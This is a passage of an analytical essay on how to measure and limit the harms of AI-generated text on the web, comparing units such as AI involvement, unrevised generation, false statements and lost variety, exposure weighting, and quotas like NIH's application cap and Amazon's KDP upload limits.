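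A significant result for content and a non-significant one for style also do not show that the two differ. With 33 months of data, the correlation of 0.24 for style has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.54, and the correlation of 0.47 for content has one from 0.15 to 0.70. These intervals overlap, so style could have converged as much as content did.

The pattern is reversed in computer programming. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors solve the same data problem. He measured similarity of wording by comparing the programs' literal text, and similarity of approach with embeddings designed for code. To check that the two measures were distinct, he wrote test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The embeddings grouped the programs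 by method, while the textual measure grouped them by variable names.

After ChatGPT's release, the wording of the programs became more similar, but their approaches did not detectably converge. The most striking example is the "seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers had long favoured 42, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9 per cent of the programs that set a seed.

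The evidence that approaches stayed varied is good but not conclusive. The number of independent directions that a contest's programs covered fell clearly for wording but stayed level for approach. However, approaches were somewhat more similar in contests with more AI-written code, with an effect about half as large as the one for wording.

Burtch attributes the difference to what people leave to the model. A competitor chooses the method herself and lets the assistant fill in the routine parts, so the routine parts converge. The same explanation could account for the opposite pattern on the web, where a site owner who gives a model only a title leaves it the ideas as well as the wording. If so, even among measures of lost variety, one can't replace another unless we know which decisions people kept for themselves.

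Variety within a page can also mislead, as van Nuenen's rewritten stories showed. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that the vocabulary of AI-generated texts was two standard deviations more varied than that of human texts. A measure based on vocabulary would therefore score a content farm's AI-generated pages higher than the writing of the people it displaces.

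### Adding the units together

A combined score puts each measure on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

*C* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄

Here the *x* values are the four measures and the weights add up to 1. A single figure is attractive because it can go in a headline, and because a search engine has to put its results in a single order. The table gives scores for two imaginary archives, from 0 (no damage) to 10.

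| | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | 9 | 3 |
| Unrevised generation | 6 | 3 |
| False statements | 2 (1% of claims) | 7 (3.5% of claims) |
| Lost variety | 3 | 4 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| **Score with half the weight on false statements** | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Archive A might hold machine-translated leaflets and Archive B human gossip. A is more damaged if all the measures have equal weight, but B is more damaged if false statements get more than about 35 per cent of the weight and the other measures share the rest. We can't determine the right weight by measurement, because it depends on how much we mind being misled compared with reading text that nobody checked.

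The scale matters as much as the weights but is easier to overlook. The table gives 10 points for an error rate of 5 per cent. If it gave 10 points for 20 per cent instead, A would score 0.5 for false statements and B would score 1.75. A would then be the more damaged again (3.3 against 2.5), even with half the weight on false statements.

Adding the measures together also counts some things twice and lets others cancel out. Every unread generated page is also AI-involved, so it raises two of the four measures. A formula with equal weights therefore puts half its weight on how texts were made. An invented battle, by contrast, raises the count of false statements but may lower the score for lost variety, so a publisher could offset some of its falsehoods by making them original.

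If one archive is worse than another on all four measures, it is worse under any positive weights, so ranking the two doesn't require a combined score. The weights affect the ranking only when the measures conflict, which is also when readers most need to see the separate figures.

### Asking readers what counts as slop

Researchers can ask people to judge whole texts and then work out which faults influenced those judgments, instead of choosing weights themselves. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* for "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. They asked 19 specialists in writing, journalism, philosophy and related fields what the word meant, and reduced the answers to seven kinds of fault: thin content, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional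 copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search questions, said whether each text was slop, and marked the faulty passages.

A slop score would count vague, padded prose, which the four units leave out and fact-checkers miss. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it can also identify slop written by people.

The copy-editors marked largely the same passages (64 to 80 per cent overlap) but hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Their chance-corrected agreement on that question (Cohen's kappa) was between −0.12 and 0.11, or close to none. The researchers caution that kappa looks worse when few texts get the label, but an alternative that allows for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors could see the same faults and disagree about whether they made the text bad, which is again the problem of how to weight the faults.

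The weights also changed with the kind of text. When the researchers analysed all the texts together, all seven faults helped predict the label. In news articles, the significant predictors were thin content, irrelevance, bias, incoherence and tone. In answers to search questions, the strongest predictors were factual errors and poor structure. Factual errors were not a significant predictor for news, perhaps because an editor who spends 10 to 15 minutes on an article will notice padding more readily than an invented quotation. A score weighted by those judgements could rate a fluent but false news story highly.

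Software can't yet replace people in judging which texts are slop. The best simple program, which used only features of sentence structure, scored 0.68 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Three language models did worse. They labelled 3 to 8 per cent of texts as slop, while people labelled about a third, and they found only about one in ten of the texts that people had labelled as slop. So a slop score would cost about as much as fact-checking and would depend more on who did the reading.

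### Keeping the figures apart

The evidence from Shaib and colleagues gives some support, but not much, to using separate indicators instead of an overall verdict. By the alternative statistic, agreement reached 0.75 for factual errors and 0.55 for thin content, well above the figures for slop as a whole. By Cohen's kappa, however, agreement was no higher than 0.18 for any fault.

The stronger reason to keep the measures separate is that they call for different remedies. A rise in false statements calls for corrections, a rise in unread pages calls for review before publication, and a loss of variety calls for something other than the usual advice. If a combined score rises from 4 to 5, a publisher or regulator can't tell from it which remedy is needed.

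Separate figures also have a drawback, because people can quote whichever suits them. A critic of AI can cite the 35 per cent of new websites, and a company that sells it can cite the failure to find more errors. One safeguard is to agree beforehand which measure will govern each decision. For instance, a health portal could rule that no gain in variety makes up for a wrong dose, while a fiction magazine might consider little except variety.

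Taking all the measurements on the same pages would also help. Dolezal and colleagues checked claims on a few hundred pages and compared embeddings across a far larger sample, then linked the two only through monthly averages. If researchers chose 1,000 pages on each of several subjects and recorded how each page was made, which of its claims were false and how much it repeated the others, they could see where AI involvement, which is easier to measure, predicts the other two. It may predict errors well among product reviews and badly among translated leaflets, a difference that an average over the whole web would hide.

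## Should pages be counted equally or by how much they are read?

A generated article that nobody opens misleads no reader, but a developer can still put it in a training set, a search engine has to store and rank it, and a chatbot may later use it to answer a question. People who measure damage to the commons therefore have to decide whether to count every page equally or weight each by its likely readership.

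### One archive, two descriptions

Suppose 100 pages give advice on pruning. Ten are guides written by gardeners, each about a different method, and each gets 900 views a month. The other 90 are unrevised AI-generated articles, all about just one of those methods, and together they get 1,000 views a month. Every page makes 20 claims. Each gardener's guide has one false claim, and each generated article has two.

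| Unit of harm | Every page counts equally | Pages count by views |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | 90% | 10% |
| Unrevised generation | 90% | 10% |
| False statements | 9.5% of claims | 5.5% of claims |
| Variety (effective number of methods) | 1.2 | 9.2 |

The left column describes what a crawler collects if it downloads everything, and the right column describes what visitors read. Exposure weighting doesn't always make the archive look healthier. If a search engine moves one generated article to the top of its results and the article gains 5,000 views, AI text rises from 10 to 40 per cent of what people read, even though nobody has published a new page.

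Counting pages equally suits some people who maintain shared collections, because a volunteer who checks submissions to an encyclopedia needs as much time for an article with three readers as for one with 3,000.

### Links as a substitute for readers

Publishers seldom reveal how many people open each page, and their raw figures include visits by software. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the security firm Imperva attributed more than 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025 to automated programs.

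Visokay and colleagues use PageRank instead, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. The score is roughly the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on the site.

People also reach pages through search engines, apps and bookmarks, so PageRank is only a rough guide to what they read. The most central sites include WordPress.org, Wix and Mozilla, which presumably get many of their links from people who use their software rather than read their pages. The method also puts every page on a site in the same tier, so a rarely read page on Harvard's site counts as central.

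The table gives results for six tiers of sites. The shares of pages and exposure are averages over all crawls since 2019. The three figures marked "assumed" are evenly spaced between their neighbours, because the researchers report that the AI share rises with each step away from the centre.

| Tier | Share of sites | Share of pages | Share of link-based exposure | Pages with AI text, August 2026 |
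|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most central | 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Upper-middle | 0.009% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Middle | 0.09% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 17% (assumed) |
| Lower-middle | 0.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 20% (assumed) |
| Bottom | 9% | 28.3% | 15.4% | 24% (assumed) |
| Least central | 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

The two least central tiers consist of the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. These tiers held 70.5 per cent of pages in August 2026 and account for 78.8 per cent of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Because they hold most of the pages, they would have contributed about two-thirds of the increase even if AI text had spread equally fast everywhere. AI text also spread in the four more central tiers, where its share rose by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 points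 in the two least central.

Differences in language, page length and type of web address explain little of the gap between tiers. When the researchers gave every tier the same mix, the AI share still ranged from 11.1 to 26.7 per cent. They also corrected for the detector's higher rate of false flags on central sites, where it wrongly flagged 7.9 per cent of old English pages in the top tier, against 2.7 per cent in the least central. However, they assume that it catches the same proportion of AI text in every tier. If large institutions revise generated drafts more thoroughly, the detector may miss more of their AI text, and the true gap would be smaller.

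### What a random surfer would meet

Visokay and colleagues define an exposure-weighted share of AI text but do not appear to report its value. We can estimate it by multiplying each tier's AI share by its share of exposure:

0.302 × 11.6 + 0.101 × 13.2 + 0.112 × 17 + 0.118 × 20 + 0.154 × 24 + 0.213 × 27.5 ≈ 18.7

By this calculation, AI text makes up about 19 per cent of what a random surfer sees, compared with about 24 per cent of pages. If we know only that the three assumed figures lie between 13.2 and 27.5, the result could be anywhere from 16 to 21 per cent. As a check, combining the same assumed figures with the tiers' shares of pages gives 23 per cent, close to the published estimate. The calculation is only approximate because the exposure shares are averages over more than seven years.

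Exposure weighting therefore lowers the figure by about a fifth. The reduction isn't larger because the random surfer still spends 37 per cent of the time on the two least central tiers. Weighting has a much larger effect on the importance of the largest sites. The top tier, with about 900 sites, holds 2 per cent of all pages with AI text but accounts for 19 per cent of the surfer's encounters with it.

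The calculation can't account for which pages people read within a site. If they mostly open the human-written pages, they see less AI text than the calculation implies.

### What people find in search results

Search results are better evidence of what people read, but the main figures come from Graphite, whose marketing business benefits from a finding that mass-produced articles rank badly.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the English-language articles in the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. A detector classified 14 per cent of these articles as mostly AI-generated, but only 7 per cent of the articles ranked first. Graphite compares these figures with its finding that AI produces about half of new articles, and concludes that AI-generated content does not perform well in search.

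The contrast is misleading because Google also ranks articles from before ChatGPT's release. A fairer comparison is with all English pages online at the time. Working back from Visokay and colleagues' latest estimate at their average growth rate suggests that about 20 per cent of English-only pages contained AI text in June 2025. That figure includes human writing edited by a model, much of which Graphite's stricter criterion excludes. Mostly generated text may therefore have been nearly as common in Google's results as on the English web as a whole.

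Graphite's evidence on ranking is more convincing. When human-written and AI-written articles appeared for the same search term, the human-written ones tended to rank higher. Age could still explain part of this, since older articles have had longer to attract links, and Graphite doesn't report matching the articles by date.

Correcting for the detector's mistakes strengthens the finding about top results. In Graphite's test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human articles and missed 0.6 per cent of generated ones. With those rates, the correction formula used earlier lowers the share of generated articles from 14 to about 10 per cent in all results, and from 7 to about 3 per cent in first place. But Axios reports that the generated test articles all came from GPT-4o, so the detector may miss more text from other models.

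The measured share of AI-generated pages in search results also depends on how they are defined. Graphite's *AI Content & Search* puts purely AI-generated pages at about 3 per cent of search results and pages that are more than half AI-generated at 12 per cent.

People can see AI-generated pages often even when those pages make up a small share of search results. If each result has a 14 per cent chance of being mostly AI-generated, independently of the others, 78 per cent of searches that return ten results will include at least one such page. That is well above *DeGenTWeb*'s figure of 43.8 per cent for how-to searches on Bing, which covers only sites that are mostly AI-generated.

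### What AI search engines cite

Chatbots that search the web often use pages that few people visit. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They retrieved the text of 19,154 cited sources and ran it through Pangram's commercial detector, which classified 3,056 of the sources, or 16 per cent, as AI-generated.

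The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8 per cent of all citations but supplied only 2.9 per cent of the AI-generated sources. Most of the sites in the study were cited just once or twice. Similarly, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with two traditional ones on nearly 56,000 questions and found that the AI engines returned less popular sites on average.

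Weighting pages by visits misses people who encounter a page's claims through a chatbot. If a chatbot repeats a claim from an obscure article to 10,000 users, the article's visitor count may hardly change.

The 16 per cent figure may be too low. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31 per cent of them. If it misses the same share of AI-generated cited sources and flags no human-written ones, the true figure is about 23 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how accurate the sources are. Some of the flagged sources are papers in PubMed Central, whose authors may have used a model only to improve their English. Readers would find it hard to distinguish this from heavier use of AI, since none of the 200 flagged pages the researchers checked disclosed any use of it.

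By Allaham and Diakopoulos's counts, AI-generated pages made up about 27 per cent of the sources that Copilot cited, 15 per cent of Gemini's, 8 per cent of Perplexity's and 7 per cent of ChatGPT's. These shares are slightly too low because the totals include sources whose text the researchers couldn't retrieve. Graphite reports 18 per cent for both ChatGPT and Perplexity. It used a different detector and examined only articles, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos also included government sites and encyclopedia entries.

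### What model developers should count

Developers who train models on the web need a different weighting, because a page can enter their training data even if no human reads it. In one week of June 2025, Anthropic's crawlers requested about 70,900 pages for every visit to a website that came from the company's products, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited in *terms.txt*.

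Equal counting is closer to what these developers need, but it gives too little weight to long pages, which contain more of the words a model learns from. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2 per cent of pages with at least 300 words contain AI text, compared with 16.7 per cent of pages with 150 to 299 words and 15.2 per cent of shorter ones. If these three groups average 900, 225 and 100 words, about 28 per cent of words are on pages with AI text. Weighting by length raises the published figure by about as much as weighting by links lowers it. Detectors work better on long texts, which may explain part of the difference between long and short pages, and the estimates by length do not allow for this.

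Developers filter out pages they consider poor and may train a model on trusted sources more than once, so they should weight each text by its length and by how often the model trains on it. Suppose a developer has 900 billion words from the web, a quarter of them on pages with AI text, and 100 billion words from old books. If the model trains on the books three times and the web pages once, about 19 per cent of its training text comes from pages with AI text. If it trained on everything once, the figure would be 22.5 per cent.

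### Pages that matter later

Even for someone who cares only about readers, the main objection to exposure weighting is that a page's current readership doesn't reliably predict whether people and AI systems will copy it later. Suppose a page has 20 readers and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a journalist will repeat its false claim in an article with 50,000 readers. On average, that chance adds 50 readers, more than the page's own 20. Kagan's reasoning about buying one chicken applies here too.

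Defenders of exposure weighting can reply that popular pages are also more likely to be copied, because more journalists see them. This is probably true of copying by people, but less clear for AI search engines, which often cite obscure sites. Their retrieval software may also favour AI text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites experiments in which dense retrievers, programs that use embeddings to find relevant passages, ranked AI-generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. One proposed explanation is that they score predictable wording as more relevant. The research reviewed in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no consistent preference in older programs that match words. In Druck and Smith's simulations, a model was also especially likely to cite articles based on its own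 earlier answers.

A compromise is to give every page some weight for its possible future influence. If a page has *v* views a month, its weight could be *v* + *b*, where *b* is the number of additional readers that an average page eventually reaches through copies and AI answers, per month of its existence. In the pruning archive, the AI share becomes

(1,000 + 90*b*) / (10,000 + 100*b*)

This is 10 per cent if *b* is zero, 37 per cent if *b* is 50, and 83 per cent if *b* is 1,000. Exposure weighting and equal counting are the extremes of this formula, so people who disagree about which to use may be disagreeing about the size of *b*.

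The right value of *b* depends on the page. If hundreds of guides to winter pruning already exist, another is unlikely to influence anyone, because a journalist or a chatbot can find the same advice elsewhere. But the only page about a rare disease in a language with few speakers could have a large influence, even if it gets little traffic now. Researchers could estimate *b* by randomly sampling little-read pages on each subject and recording, over several years, how often other pages and AI answers repeat their claims.

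## What a quota permits under each unit

Researchers can publish an equal count and a weighted count side by side, but anyone who sets a limit has to choose one. A quota is a numerical limit on a counted quantity, and it needs five parts: a unit, a population of texts, a period, a level, and someone responsible for keeping to it. "No more than a fifth of the web should be AI" specifies little beyond a level, so nobody could tell whether a particular publisher had complied. A complete quota might limit unrevised AI-generated pages to 20 per cent of the new pages a website publishes in a calendar year, and the owner would pay a fine for exceeding that limit.

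The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States, has a quota with all five parts. Since September 2025, NIH (2025) has accepted at most six grant applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Training grants and conference grants don't count. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, an application counts toward the year in which NIH's advisory council is due to review it, so a proposal submitted in the autumn of 2025 can use up part of the allowance for 2026.

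### A thousand new pages

The table uses invented figures for a hypothetical public advice website to show how much the unit matters. The site has many contributors and publishes 1,000 new pages in a year, and its board wants a 20 per cent limit. In this example, someone checked the translations and summaries before they went online.

| Kind of page | Pages | Words per page | Share of claims that are false |
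|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human text | 520 | 600 | 3% |
| AI-edited text | 180 | 600 | 3% |
| Machine translation | 80 | 600 | 5% |
| AI summary | 40 | 600 | 6% |
| AI draft revised by a person | 60 | 600 | 4% |
| Unrevised generation | 120 | 1,500 | 7% |

The same 1,000 pages comply with some versions of the limit and breach others.

| What the limit counts | Share | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any AI involvement | 48% | Breached |
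| Translations, summaries and AI drafts | 30% | Breached |
| AI drafts, revised or not | 18% | Met |
| Unrevised generation, by page | 12% | Met |
| Unrevised generation, by word | 25% | Breached |

The share by word is higher because the unrevised pages are long, with 180,000 of the site's 708,000 new words. The shares also depend on the assumption that someone checked the translations and summaries. If nobody had read them, they would also count as unrevised, and the share by page would double to 24 per cent.

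If the quota allowed AI involvement in at most 200 of the site's 1,000 pages, the site could publish 200 pages of invented medical advice that no one had read before publication, but it could not publish 201 pages in which AI had only corrected the commas.

Whether a real collection meets a quota can depend just as much on the unit. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books sold on Amazon. It flagged some AI text in 37 per cent of the books, and more than a quarter of the text in 20 per cent. The books in this second group brought in 12 per cent of sales in the months around release. The sample would therefore exceed a 15 per cent limit on such books if the limit applied to titles, but not if it applied to sales.

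The choice of population can also change the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that hardly anyone bought. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) sampled Amazon e-books of every kind, including those without sales, and found AI text in more than half of the 2025 releases. The samples also differ in period and genre, but a regulator who applied a level from one study to the other's population could easily set a limit that nearly everyone met or nearly everyone breached.

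### Deleting pages or adding them

The board's limit is a share, so the site can meet it without removing anything. To cut AI involvement from 48 to 20 per cent, it could keep all 480 AI-involved pages and add 1,400 unaided ones. The added pages needn't be good or new, so a contributor could upload gardening columns from Victorian newspapers, for example. If the site deleted pages instead, it would have to remove 350 of the 480, because each deletion also shrinks the total.

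Under an absolute limit of 200 AI-involved pages a year, the site has to drop 280, and it can't avoid this by adding human text. But the limit doesn't adjust for a site's size. A site with 10,000 new pages could use AI on only 2 per cent of them, while a site with 150 could generate them all.

The better kind of limit depends on the harm. An absolute limit better protects volunteers who need 20 minutes to check a page, because they will spend 40 hours on the 120 unrevised pages no matter how many good pages surround them. A reader who opens a page at random cares about the proportion, so the added human pages are an improvement for her if they answer her question.

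### A limit on errors

Suppose each page makes ten checkable claims. With the error rates in the table, 382 of the 10,000 claims are false, or 3.82 per cent. If the board sets a limit of 3 per cent and deletes every unrevised page, 298 of the remaining 8,800 claims are still false, or 3.39 per cent. To meet the limit by deletion, the board would also have to remove all the translations, summaries and revised drafts.

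Even then the site would have no margin, because its unaided writers get 3 per cent of their claims wrong. If the limit applied to each writer separately, those less careful than average would breach it without ever using a model, so an error limit can't be a limit on AI alone.

Correcting pages works better than deleting them. If the board corrected only the 84 false claims on the unrevised pages, 298 of 10,000 claims (2.98 per cent) would be false, and the site would comply. Deleting the pages removes the same 84 false claims but also removes 1,116 true ones.

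An error limit also has to be applied to a large number of claims. On a page with ten claims, one mistake makes the error rate 10 per cent, which is well over a 3 per cent limit. If mistakes are spread at random, 26 per cent of the unaided pages and 52 per cent of the unrevised pages contain at least one. Judging the whole site avoids this problem but takes more work. An inspector sampling claims at random would have to check about 1,750 of them before the margin of error became smaller than the gap between 3.82 and 3 per cent. At ten minutes a claim, that would take at least 290 hours.

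### A limit on lost variety

Let the 880 pages other than unrevised generation cover 88 topics evenly, with ten pages on each. The effective number of topics, which allows for how evenly the pages are spread, is then 88. If the 120 unrevised pages crowd evenly into four of these topics, each of the four has 40 pages, or 4 per cent of the total, and the other 84 have 1 per cent each:

1 / (84 × 0.01² + 4 × 0.04²) ≈ 68

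If the 120 pages instead cover twelve new topics, with ten pages on each, the effective number rises to 100. Unrevised pages make up 12 per cent of the site in both cases, so any limit on their number or share permits both cases or neither. A diversity limit therefore has to apply to the measure of variety itself, for example by requiring an effective number of at least 75.

The board would also have to specify which version of the measure it meant. The entropy version, which gives rare topics more weight, is about 80 for the crowded site, so the site would meet a minimum of 75 under that version but miss it under the other.

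Assigning responsibility is harder still. Suppose twelve contributors each wrote ten of the crowded pages, and each kept to a single topic. The first contributor lowers the effective number from 88 to 87. The last lowers it by 1.9, because the four topics are already crowded when she publishes. Both did the same thing, but a rule that charged people for the change they caused would charge the last contributor about twice as much.

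### What existing limits count

Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing and NIH both limit how much each person may submit, regardless of how they wrote it. Kindle Direct Publishing has lowered its limit more than once.

| Limit on new titles | In force from | Most titles in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a day | 2023 | 1,095 |
| 10 a week | 2025 | 520 |
| 2 a week in each format | 21 September 2026 | 104 in each format |

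In 2023, as Publishers Weekly reported, Amazon said it had not "seen a spike" in publishing but wanted to protect against abuse, and expected the change to affect very few publishers. The latest announcement, quoted in Holloway's *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (2026), gives only the aim of maintaining "a positive publishing experience for all authors" and doesn't mention AI. Holloway, a news editor for an association of self-published authors, thinks AI-generated titles have clearly been the reason all along. Amazon's help page *Create a Book* invites people who regularly create many titles to ask for an exception.

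Amazon seems not to have changed its definition of AI-generated text. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares 94 archived copies of the company's content guidelines with the current page and finds the same wording on AI since September 2023. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

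The early limits didn't stop the number of books from growing. According to Reimers and Waldfogel's NBER paper *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 140,000–150,000 in 2023 to about 300,000 by late 2025. They might have risen faster without a limit. The paper mentions the limit but doesn't estimate its effect, and its data end before the cut to two titles a week.

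The limits probably had little effect because few people publish enough to reach them. The most prolific author names in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study produced dozens of books a year, far below the hundreds that Amazon then allowed. Among 385 names that released more books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their output. The busiest quarter of these names accounted for 60.5 per cent of the later books, so output was uneven but did not come from a handful of people.

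The latest limit could affect more authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention one who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names. If she used a single Amazon account and the limit applies to accounts, she was well within the 2025 limit but would now have to halve her e-book output.

A limit per person doesn't limit the total. At 104 e-books a year each, about 35,000 accounts could together publish 300,000 a month.

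NIH introduced its limit after finding that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round, which it said could unfairly strain its reviewers. Unrevised web pages are a burden for the same reason, since they take less time to produce than to check. NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people and didn't estimate in its notice how much reviewing time it would save.

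NIH also won't consider applications if AI has substantially developed them or any of their sections. It can enforce the six-application limit from its own records, but to enforce the AI rule it uses detectors, and universities may ask scientists for a declaration. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application. Counting applications is easier, which may explain why an organisation worried about AI would limit submissions rather than AI use, even though the limit also stops a scientist who writes her seventh application without AI.

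A third approach is to select which titles to accept. Holloway reports that the e-book company Rakuten Kobo rejected 45 per cent of the titles people tried to upload, and that its representative Michael Tamblyn said this left his team more time for human authors. Selection lets through a good writer who publishes a lot, but unlike a numerical limit, it requires somebody to judge every title.

### Who bears the cost of a limit

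A limit per person restricts people who publish a lot, whereas a limit on AI involvement would mainly restrict newcomers. In a sample from eight categories of e-book, Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in over 40 per cent of the 2023–2025 releases by authors who had published nothing before 2023, compared with about 10 per cent of those by returning authors. The newcomers include people who flood the market and people who couldn't have written a book without help, and a limit on AI involvement would apply equally to both.

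Fewer books would not necessarily leave readers better off. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI-containing titles increased readers' consumer surplus from new books (the value they got beyond what they paid) by about 7 per cent in 2025, or by 3 to 10 per cent under other assumptions about how readily readers switch between books. That gain is small given that releases have nearly tripled since 2022, but a limit that removed all the AI-containing books would eliminate it.

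Authors may still lose. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books with no detected AI text released in 2023 and 2025, over the same period around launch. They found that revenue per book had fallen in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 per cent in fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common. The comparison can't prove that AI caused the decline, since genres differ in other ways. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before 2023 have published more since then. These results are compatible, because an author can publish more books and earn less from each.

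Readers get a little more choice, and writers share the money among more titles, so part of the disagreement over whether the surge in books is harmful is about whose loss to count. A limit of two e-books a week doesn't distinguish between books that readers value and books they ignore, so it would reduce the benefit to readers along with the crowding for writers.

### How people would respond

A website owner who must remove 350 AI-involved pages will probably keep the most profitable ones. If generated product reviews earn more advertising revenue than translated vaccination leaflets, she would remove the leaflets first, and the site would lose some of its most useful AI text. Some publishers will also try to disguise generated text, so any limit that relies on detectors becomes less reliable as more money depends on it.

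A limit on unrevised generation encourages token revision. Changing a word or two on each of the 120 unrevised pages might take a minute a page, or two hours, compared with 40 hours for proper checks. Inspections could make this less attractive. Suppose an inspector examines 5 per cent of pages and asks whoever signed off each one to show the evidence for its claims. Skipping the check saves 19 minutes a page, so to deter it, the penalty for a failed page must add more than 19/0.05 = 380 minutes of work for the publisher. A penalty equal to the time saved would be too small, because 19 out of 20 pages would not be inspected.

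Publishers can also lower their share by changing the length of their pages. If the site merged its 120 unrevised pages into 60 pages of 3,000 words, the share by page would fall from 12 to 6 per cent, although the amount of unchecked text would stay the same. Under a limit by word, the site would do better to cut each of the 120 pages to 600 words, which would lower the share from 25 to 12 per cent.

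Amazon's limit on titles has a similar gap. The *Boxed and Bundles Edition Guidelines (eBook format only)* allow two or more books to form a single product, so the limit doesn't cap the number of words. The limit also applies separately to each format. Holloway says an author can publish two books a week in all three formats, but his description doesn't rule out publishing six different books, two in each format.

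An error limit encourages vagueness and padding. The site makes 10,000 claims, of which 382 are false. It could meet the 3 per cent limit by adding 2,734 true claims, or fewer than three obvious facts per page, such as that apples grow on trees. Vagueness would harm readers more than padding. The publisher doesn't know which of her claims are false, so she would have to remove the kinds that are most often wrong or easiest to refute, such as doses, dates and prices, which are often what readers came for. A minimum number of supported claims per page would discourage vagueness but encourage padding, so an inspector would have to judge whether the claims were worth making.

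Requiring a minimum amount of variety might produce artificial variety. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found ways to make AI-generated product ideas almost as diverse as human ones, including pooling ideas from several companies' models and giving a model different personas or constraints. Generating more ideas also covered more of the possibilities. If these techniques led a gardening site to cover twelve neglected topics accurately, the requirement would have achieved its purpose.

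A site owner could generate the same winter pruning guide in the voices of a retired teacher, a monk and a teenager. The effective number of topics would stay the same, because all three pages are about winter pruning, but a measure based on embeddings might show much more diversity, because the wording differs. A diversity limit is therefore harder to satisfy with personas if it counts topics or claims, though someone then has to define what counts as a topic or claim.

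Limits per person give people a reason to spread their work across several names. An author may open extra accounts in relatives' names, and a laboratory with 12 good proposals can put a junior scientist in charge of half of them. The second case may be harmless, or even good for the junior scientist. Announcing the limit also helps people who want to get around it. A 2023 podcast from the Self-Publishing Advice Center discussed this danger and noted that Amazon had at first kept its daily limit private so that it could adjust it freely. But honest authors can't plan around a secret limit.

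### What a model can apply by itself

A company that develops a language model could build in some limits that apply whenever someone uses it. These limits can only concern the information available to the model, which is usually one request and one reply.

| Limit | What a model could do in one reply | Who has to see more |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Restrict how much of a writer's text it changes | The site or platform, to calculate a share |
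| Unrevised generation | List the claims that a person should check | The publisher, who knows whether anyone did |
| False statements | Leave out or qualify claims that fall below a set confidence | An inspector who samples many pages |
| Lost variety | Choose at random among equally good options | Someone with access to the whole collection |
| Submissions per person | Nothing | Whoever registers the accounts |

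A quota could, for instance, let a model that edits text change at most a fifth of the words. This limits AI involvement within a page but does not limit the share of pages that involve AI. It is also easy to exceed through repeated edits. If a writer submits her text three times and the model changes a random fifth of the words each time, only about half of the words are still her own.

For errors, a developer can apply the 3 per cent limit by having the model state a claim without qualification only when it is at least 97 per cent confident. If its confidence is accurate, so that claims it holds with 97 per cent confidence are right 97 times in 100, at most 3 per cent of its unqualified claims will be false on average. Nobody needs to see the other pages to apply this rule. It is hard, though, to make the confidence accurate on every subject and to keep the model from becoming so cautious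 that its advice is useless.

A model can't determine whether anyone will read its draft before publication. It could attach a list of claims to check, such as each dose and date, which would speed up a conscientious reviewer's work, but an owner who publishes 400 articles without reading them will ignore the lists too. Only the publisher knows what happened after the model replied, so this limit depends on his records and on someone with the power to inspect them.

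Random choice can protect some variety one reply at a time, even though a page's effect depends on all the others. If the 120 writers had each asked a model to suggest a topic, and it had picked at random from the twelve missing ones, the pages would have spread out fairly evenly without any coordination. The effective number of topics would have averaged about 99, compared with 100 for a perfect spread. This only works if the model knows which topics are missing and the user doesn't mind which one she gets. Someone who asks how to prune a diseased tree needs the best answer, even if everyone else has received the same one.

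A platform can see everything on its own site and which account published it, so it can enforce shares, check samples for errors and measure variety. But it can't see what the same person publishes elsewhere, so an author who reaches Amazon's limit can upload more books to another shop, and a website owner can register another domain.

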